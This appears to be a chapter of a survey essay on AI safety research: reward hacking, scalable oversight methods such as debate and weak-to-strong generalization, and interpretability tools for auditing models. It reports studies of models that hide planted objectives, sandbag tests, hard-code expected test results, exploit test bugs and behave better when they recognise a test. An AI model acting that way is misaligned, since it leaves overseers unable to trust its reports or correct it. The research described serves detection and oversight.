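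Reward hacking is also becoming an ordinary engineering subject. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes how it has spread from final answers to the reasoning that leads to them. Some developers score each step of a model's reasoning and reward the sum, so a model can make up for a bad step with several good ones. Four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 2.8, while two sound steps that score 0.8 each add up to only 1.6. If the reward is the lowest score instead, the first chain gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.8. According to the survey, this change substantially reduces the problem, but every extra reward gives the model something else to exploit.

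The spread of RL has also made reward hacking harder to study. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), major developers made RL part of their standard training after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The experimenters therefore used models from before that change, so that any hacking they observed would come from the training they did themselves.

### Commercial demand and safety research

Learning from human preferences has attracted far more mainstream attention than reward hacking did at first. Skalse and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed paper focused on reward hacking before Pan and colleagues' 2022 study, which came five years after Christiano and colleagues published their method for learning from human preferences. The field has since grown, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines a question that Gao and colleagues left open: how overoptimization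 depends on the number of comparisons. Nobody has counted how many of the newer researchers have a safety motive.

Safety-motivated researchers played a large part in starting both lines of work. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, worked on Pan's study, and David Krueger, who wrote a report on human survival with Critch, worked on Skalse's. Gao and colleagues hoped their results would help avoid dangerous misalignment in future systems. Learning from human feedback has older academic roots, but it moved from simulated robots to a commercial language model entirely through projects with stated concerns about alignment.

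Critch's forecast that preference learning would not be neglected has held up well. He also predicted that if another way of training replaced reinforcement learning, preference learning would soon follow, and DPO is a good example of preference learning without reinforcement learning. His explanation, demand from advertisers, has some support, since Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to earlier methods for ranking search results, some of which learned from users' clicks. But Pan and colleagues cite YouTube as an example of a misspecified reward in the same industry, because it put too much weight on how long people watched and made its users less satisfied.

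Training on human feedback probably spread because of commercial demand, but safety research better explains why the technique was ready in 2022. Other researchers were already training language models to follow instructions on collections of standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested models trained on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, on requests from OpenAI's customers. The models beat OpenAI's baseline only 30% and 27% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. OpenAI chose the requests and hired the judges, so the test favored its own method. Still, the gap suggests that companies would have had a good reason to adopt human feedback no matter who had developed it. Without the safety-motivated researchers, companies might well have arrived at something similar a few years later.

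Learning from human feedback has made models much more useful, but it only partly addresses the safety problem. It trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, and people can misjudge which answers are good. Companies have a strong reason to fix reward hacking that customers notice, such as padded answers or programs that pass their tests but don't work. They have less reason to fix it when the result looks right to everyone who checks it.

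## Scalable oversight

Training on human feedback is limited by how well the evaluator can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. If a flawed version looks better than a sound one, the reviewer will prefer it, and training will make such flaws more common.

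In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how well people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling an image, and can at least judge others, such as the simulated robot's backflip. For harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Waiting for results does not help much either, because the feedback can arrive too slowly to train a model. A city, for example, could judge a new transit system only after several years.

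The meaning of "scalable oversight" shifted. In *Concrete Problems*, a cleaning robot's owner could answer a question about any single object but didn't have time to answer thousands. Later researchers worked mostly on questions that people could not answer correctly even with plenty of time.

### Debate

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published three proposals in 2018: debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. Amplification assumes that people can break hard questions into easier ones. Debate and recursive reward modeling assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take a computer a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick.

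In debate, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and each agent is trained to win. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob dispute how many primes there are from 1 to 16. Alice claims there are seven, but there are six. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to count all the primes. In each round, Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her claim is false.

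| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for the two halves | True numbers | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. However Alice divides her totals, at least one half contains a false claim. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to pick. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

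The same reasoning gives a general result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfectly played debates, that judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy, since real agents do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

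"AI Safety via Debate" reported a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the agents chose them. The 88.9% figure is for games in which the dishonest agent had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the judge was right 74.4% of the time.

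Human judges may be less reliable than this classifier. Irving and colleagues worried that people would side with a false statement they already believed, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar weakness as a challenge for scalable oversight. A debate about advanced mathematics might also depend on a step that uses concepts the judge has never learned. And many arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence, so they have no single false step like "15 is prime" for an opponent to expose.

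### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model:

1. The person breaks a question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
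3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. The person uses the improved model to tackle harder questions.

For example, someone who wants to know the biggest risks in a hundred-page design might ask the model about each part separately, and then about the parts of each part. At first the model's help is useless, and it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. Later, the person and several copies of the model can together answer questions that one copy cannot, which gives the model something new to learn.

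Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers in ordinary training. But the researchers pointed out that a short program took the person's place, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up real problems.

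In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people judge another agent's work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imagined training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so other agents would summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people could train the assistants with ordinary feedback. The novel-writing agent could later help people evaluate work on even harder tasks.

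The evaluation has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies from existing books, for instance, the agent may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues also left open whether errors accumulate from one generation of agents to the next. If each generation were only 95% as reliable as the last and nothing corrected the mistakes, the tenth would be about 60% as reliable as the person who started the process. They suggested that training agents to look for such mistakes might keep them from accumulating.

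### People working with an unreliable model

These ideas were hard to test while AI systems were weaker than the people supervising them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test them anyway, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results at the end.

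In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other had five minutes for each question from QuALITY, a reading test, about stories of roughly 5,000 words. All the questions had four options. The table gives accuracy in percent.

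| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic, and they caught some errors by restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question.

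The experiment used only 100 questions per condition and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This kept the participants weaker than the model, as the design requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system could not do. They were also overconfident. On MMLU, their combined vote was right only 81% of the time when its stated confidence was 99%.

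### Debates between language models

Early experiments on debate were discouraging. In two studies from 2022, people read one or two rounds of arguments about QuALITY stories they had too little time to finish, and the arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested a freer format in which debaters quoted from the story and judges could take part. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 debated instead.

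*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results. Two copies of a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds. A tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Judges who never saw the story chose between the two answers. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

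| Help for the judge | Human judges, % right | Model judges, % right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| One consultant | 78 | 54 |
| Two debaters | 88 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and using the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Ordinary feedback training resembles consultancy, because a single model learns to win a person's approval and nobody argues the other side.

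This experiment gives the debaters more information than the judge, but not more ability. A judge who could read the story would not need the debaters, whereas a person may be unable to follow a superhuman mathematician even with a textbook. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. On most of them, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model.

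Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant was wrong half the time. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate usually helped, though judges did better when they read the article themselves. Without hidden information, the benefit was small or absent. A GPT-3.5 judge did slightly better with debate than alone, the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant, and the weakest judge did worse with debate. Adding more rounds of argument made no difference.

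Kenton and colleagues also tested having the stronger model defend the answer it would choose itself. On text-only tasks with no hidden information, it chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. Judges in a debate noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected some right ones.

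The researchers were still optimistic about debate, partly because language models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging arguments, and training them as judges might help. They also had not trained the debaters to win, which is central to the original proposal. Such training could make honest debaters better at exposing errors and dishonest ones better at hiding them. The models in the experiment had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying.

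### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn the right lesson from a weak supervisor's flawed labels. A pretrained model may already know whether a piece of code does what the user asked, so the supervisor would only have to bring out that knowledge. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, and for comparison trained the same large model on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

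PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is 60% accurate, and the large one reaches 72% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct answers. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 60%. If the large model had only copied the small model's answers, its accuracy would have been 60% and the PGR zero.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 22 language tasks using labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-4 usually recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and the supervisor. It reproduced only some of the supervisor's mistakes, although its training rewarded it for copying them. The researchers then also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even those that contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student model, this raised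 the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The results were worse on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, where the models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. In chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, improved recovery in chess but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences.

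Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder. Their models had learned from text written by people, which already contained the knowledge they needed, but a superhuman model might have knowledge that no one has written down. Such a model would also be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to give the answers its human supervisor would give, mistakes included, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating GPT-2. Rewarding confidence would not help if the model were confident about the supervisor's opinion instead of the truth.

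Later theoretical work describes when the method can succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model's error is lower than its weak teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and their disagreement on the same scale is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. According to the paper, the main limits come from the teacher, which must generalize well and be well calibrated, and from the training objective, because too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors. Better calibration, one of the problems mainstream research was expected to take up, would also help with oversight.

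According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and others studied in 2025 how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They estimated the probability that oversight succeeds for gaps of different sizes. This matters because a method that works when GPT-3.5 judges a somewhat stronger model may fail when the gap is much larger.

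### The same problem under other names?

AI companies also supervise their models in ways they seldom call scalable oversight. One is process supervision, or judging each step of a model's reasoning rather than only its final answer. Burns and colleagues list a 2023 paper on it by Lightman and others alongside amplification and recursive reward modeling, because the method breaks a large judgment into smaller ones. It addresses the problem of scalable oversight when a person can check every step but not the whole solution. It does not help with a step the person cannot follow, or with a model whose written reasoning differs from what led to its answer.

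Automatic graders are language models that score other models' answers. Kenton and colleagues cite studies in which graders agreed closely with people, though with systematic biases. Agreement with people is a sensible goal for a company that wants to replace expensive human ratings, but it is the wrong goal when people cannot judge the answers, because a grader that matches human opinion perfectly will miss the same flaws they do. Graders contribute to scalable oversight only if they find errors that unaided people would not.

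Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as a program's tests. Christiano and colleagues wrote in their amplification paper that producing a training signal is trivial when a computer can evaluate the goal. They proposed amplification for other tasks, such as setting economic policy. Training on verifiable rewards therefore avoids the oversight problem by using only tasks that a computer can check. It may also make the problem more urgent, since it can make a model more skilled than the people who review its other work. The checks are also imperfect, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in its tests.

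Kenton and colleagues also describe several debate projects with commercial uses, in which language models argue with each other to improve translation, mathematics or factual accuracy. These projects typically use a judge as strong as the debaters, so they do not test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model. One study found that on reasoning tasks, such debates did no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers.

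Process supervision is the best example of mainstream researchers working on scalable oversight under another name, though it covers only part of the problem. The other lines of work share techniques with scalable oversight but have different goals.

### Who joined, and when

Researchers motivated by safety started this field. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, had also worked on learning from human preferences, and Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems*. David Krueger, later Critch's co-author, worked on recursive reward modeling as an intern at DeepMind. The researchers borrowed heavily from older work, including complexity theory and programs that learn board games by playing against themselves, but nobody had applied that work to scalable oversight before.

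The first large experiments came mostly from researchers at AI companies and safety organizations. Bowman's team worked at Anthropic, Kenton's at Google DeepMind, and Burns's in an OpenAI group devoted to aligning superhuman AI. Khan and four of his co-authors had ties to University College London or a speech technology company, but others came from Anthropic and the safety organizations Redwood Research, FAR AI and MATS.

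University groups with ordinary funding took up scalable oversight after 2023, particularly weak-to-strong generalization. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combined several weak models into a better supervisor. DARPA, the U.S. National Science Foundation and the Air Force funded the work, as did Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan. The paper cites other weak-to-strong papers on computer vision and statistical theory. The topic is easy for academics to enter because it requires no human participants and can be studied with any pair of models. It also resembles established research on learning from unreliable labels.

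Funding does not show what motivates these groups, though. *EnsemW2S* gives its aim as generalizing from human-level to superhuman-level data, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* ends with the hope of contributing to human-aligned AI. These statements could be sincere or just a convention of papers on the subject. Scalable oversight is also still a small field, with 164 papers at the main conferences since 2019. Academics have joined it, but the evidence does not show that researchers without a safety motive do most of the work, so scalable oversight does not count as taken up.

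Researchers have turned three untested proposals into experiments with measurable results. Debate clearly helps when the judge lacks information, but researchers have not shown that it reliably helps when the judge lacks ability, which is the harder and more important case. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that verifying an oversight method is itself difficult, because the tasks that require it are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate. Every experiment described here measured success against known correct answers.

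Research on scalable oversight fits the safety problem better than most work on robustness does, because its designers started from that problem. But companies have begun to automate oversight without waiting for this research to succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety evaluations. It warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight, and calls for research on how to check it. Because people are slow and expensive, companies have a strong commercial reason to automate supervision even if the automated supervisor doesn't catch the errors that people would miss.

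## Interpretability for auditing models

Overseers, whether people or AI systems, usually judge a model by its outputs, so a model with hidden problems could pass by behaving well whenever someone tests it. Researchers can also look for problems inside the model. This is a form of interpretability, but much interpretability research has had a different purpose.

A bank that uses a model to reject a loan application may have to tell the applicant or a regulator which facts contributed to the rejection. The bank can work backward from that one decision. An auditor who examines a language model for unwanted objectives has no particular decision to start from and does not know what those objectives might be.

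### Explaining a single decision

Governments and companies had their own reasons to want explanations, as the EU's privacy law and DARPA's funding suggest. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentioned regulation, debugging and detecting bias as possible uses for explanations.

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient,

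E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the input and S is the model's score for a label. The gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model with two inputs and the score S = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1), so the score is three times as sensitive to x₁. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 2, this gives (0, 2), and only x₂ seems to matter.

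LIME and SHAP can explain a model's decisions without using its gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple, readable model to them. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 30% chance of approval with no information, 50% given only her high income, 40% given only her lack of debts, and 80% given both. Her income adds 20 points if it is included first and 40 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. Her lack of debts accounts for the other 20 points of the 50-point increase.

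A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to detect this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the answers, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a medical scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

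Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were random and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps when much of the network had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. The outline probably came from the photograph, because multiplying by the input copies some of the photograph's structure into the map.

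*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that all the methods that left gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, gave different explanations when the model's weights were randomized. The tests can therefore rule out a bad method, but passing them does not prove that an explanation is right. Even an accurate map covers only one input. If a model misbehaves only with certain users, maps of its conversations with everyone else may show nothing wrong.

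### Circuits

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a more ambitious approach: trying to work out the algorithm inside a network, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. He and other OpenAI researchers first used the term publicly in 2020, in a series of posts on image classifiers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah chose the name to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust.

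A circuit is a group of a network's components that together reproduce its behavior on a narrow task. A well-known example in language models involves attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model can predict B because some heads locate an earlier A and others attend to the token that followed it. The same mechanism can help a model complete a name that appeared earlier in a document.

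Researchers test such an explanation by changing the heads' activations and checking whether the prediction changes as expected. Without this step, they would know only that the heads are active when the model predicts B. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the explanation also leaves out how the model recognizes a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another one.

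Circuits are harder to find when a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Neurons may do this because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. An auditor then can't label the neurons one at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate these overlapping patterns. Researchers use one in four steps:

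1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the SAE to describe each activation as a combination of a few features, chosen from a much larger set.
3. They or another language model label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
4. They change a feature's strength and check whether the model's output changes in the way the label suggests.

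Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations for the training step:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

Here x is the activation, z lists the strengths of the features, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to reduce the penalty L, which rises with the reconstruction error and the number of active features.

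For example, suppose an activation is the pair of numbers (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 2λ for using two features and λ for using one, so training favors the single feature. In a technique called steering, researchers can then raise that feature's strength from 5 to 10, which changes the activation to (6, 8), and see how the model's answer changes.

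Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards short, accurate descriptions of a model's activations, which need not match the concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### Simple methods that did better

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers have tested SAEs on practical tasks instead. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, and the other was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings,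 so a zero on any of them made it zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC, %) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 94.2 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 94.0 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 91.4 | – |
| SAE | 69.5 | 0.165 |
| SAE, features chosen with labeled examples | 91.7 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. Both beat the SAE at detecting concepts, and so did a classifier that only counted words. Choosing the SAE's features with labeled examples nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the SAE's weak performance to poor automatic labels, which often described particular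 words instead of broader ideas.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to safety, detecting users' harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on requests that included some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

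In 2025 the team decided to give research on improving SAEs lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless. They had helped it notice that its detectors could rely on irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods spotted such problems about as well. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, because if they were a big advance, they should have clearly outperformed other methods on more tasks.

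Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* in 2026. They labeled features by matching them with the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering with SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. They thought the comparison with prompting was unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. However, their procedure kept at most the 50 best matches for each set of posts and removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a typical feature may not.

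A better defense of SAEs, at least for auditing, is that nobody has to choose the concept beforehand. Training a linear probe for harmful intent requires labeled examples of it. An auditor who does not suspect a particular objective has no examples to label, but could still look through an SAE's features for something strange. Smith and colleagues were most hopeful about this kind of exploratory work, and cited an auditing experiment as an example.

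### Searching for a planted objective

That experiment was *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and then trained it to conceal the objective when questioned. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This was an advance on 2022, when Hendrycks complained that the field could not find a function planted in a model. But the teams may not have needed interpretability, because some of the techniques Marks and colleagues used work without any access to the model's internals. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message, which may contain information that the model has learned to withhold from its own answers.

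In another auditing game in 2025, the hidden behavior was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone, which gave a reason to examine the models' internals.

Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. For each behavior, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using examples either of good concealment alone or of both concealment and confession.

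The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0 |
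| Writing the user's messages, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2 |
| Supplying the start of an answer, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools do not require access to the model's internals. Tools that do require it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had seen only examples of good concealment. On models trained with examples of both concealment and confession, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall.

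In a few cases, an SAE clearly helped. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific laws. In one version of the test, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the tools that automatically varied their prompts found it in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that examined the model's internals helped the agent find this. Having the model write users' messages did help, because it wrote as users from Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated people from other companies.

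The agent also missed evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and the SAE's features for it included the format of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. A person or a more capable agent might have made better use of the clue, so these results may underestimate what SAEs can contribute.

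### Words a model has not said

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into words that it is inclined to use, now or later, even if it never does. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation h at one position affected the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions and a thousand prompts:

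J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

The lens then gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, softmax(W · norm(J h)), where W is the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next token. Because J is an average over many contexts, the top-scoring tokens show what the activation h generally makes the model more likely to say. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the activation, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. Its results for early layers are therefore often unreadable.

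The lens picks out part of the model's activity, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. Words in the J-space can describe an intermediate conclusion. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug, or search results with instructions hidden in them, the lens showed that the model had detected the problem. The model also uses these representations in its reasoning. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

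Anthropic's researchers also used the lens in alignment evaluations. Words such as "leverage" and "panic" appeared in the J-space though the model's answers did not mention them. Sometimes "fake" or "fictional" appeared, a sign that the model recognized the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before. This matters for oversight because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use.

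The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in one that exploited flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. An auditor who already knows what a model does wrong will recognize such words more easily, so a blind test would be more demanding. The lens also mainly identifies concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, though it struggled with complex reasoning. A bad habit that doesn't need such reasoning might therefore never appear in the J-space.

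### Two communities

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining language models for years before the safety community joined them. From about 2016 they trained probes to find grammatical information in a model's activations and traced behaviors to particular neurons and attention heads. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

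Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how a separate community formed around Olah's approach. His colleagues turned from images to language in 2021, after several moved to Anthropic. Many newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that language models threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. NLP researchers often did not know about this work, and complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. One such method copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what it affects. An influential guide by a safety-motivated researcher credited it to a 2022 paper, although others had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

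Strictly, "mechanistic" refers to explanations of the causal steps inside a network, but people have also come to use it for any study of a model's internals, for anything the newer community produces, or for interpretability research in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many NLP researchers adopted the label partly because students and funders were interested. Charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for such work.

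The AI safety and mainstream machine learning communities now overlap considerably. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organizations such as Apollo Research, and universities including Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that people can also use interpretability to learn from a model, a scientific aim that does not depend on any view about its risks. The two communities also share funding. Open Philanthropy, for example, helped fund the work of Wu and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford.

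### Interpretability in general

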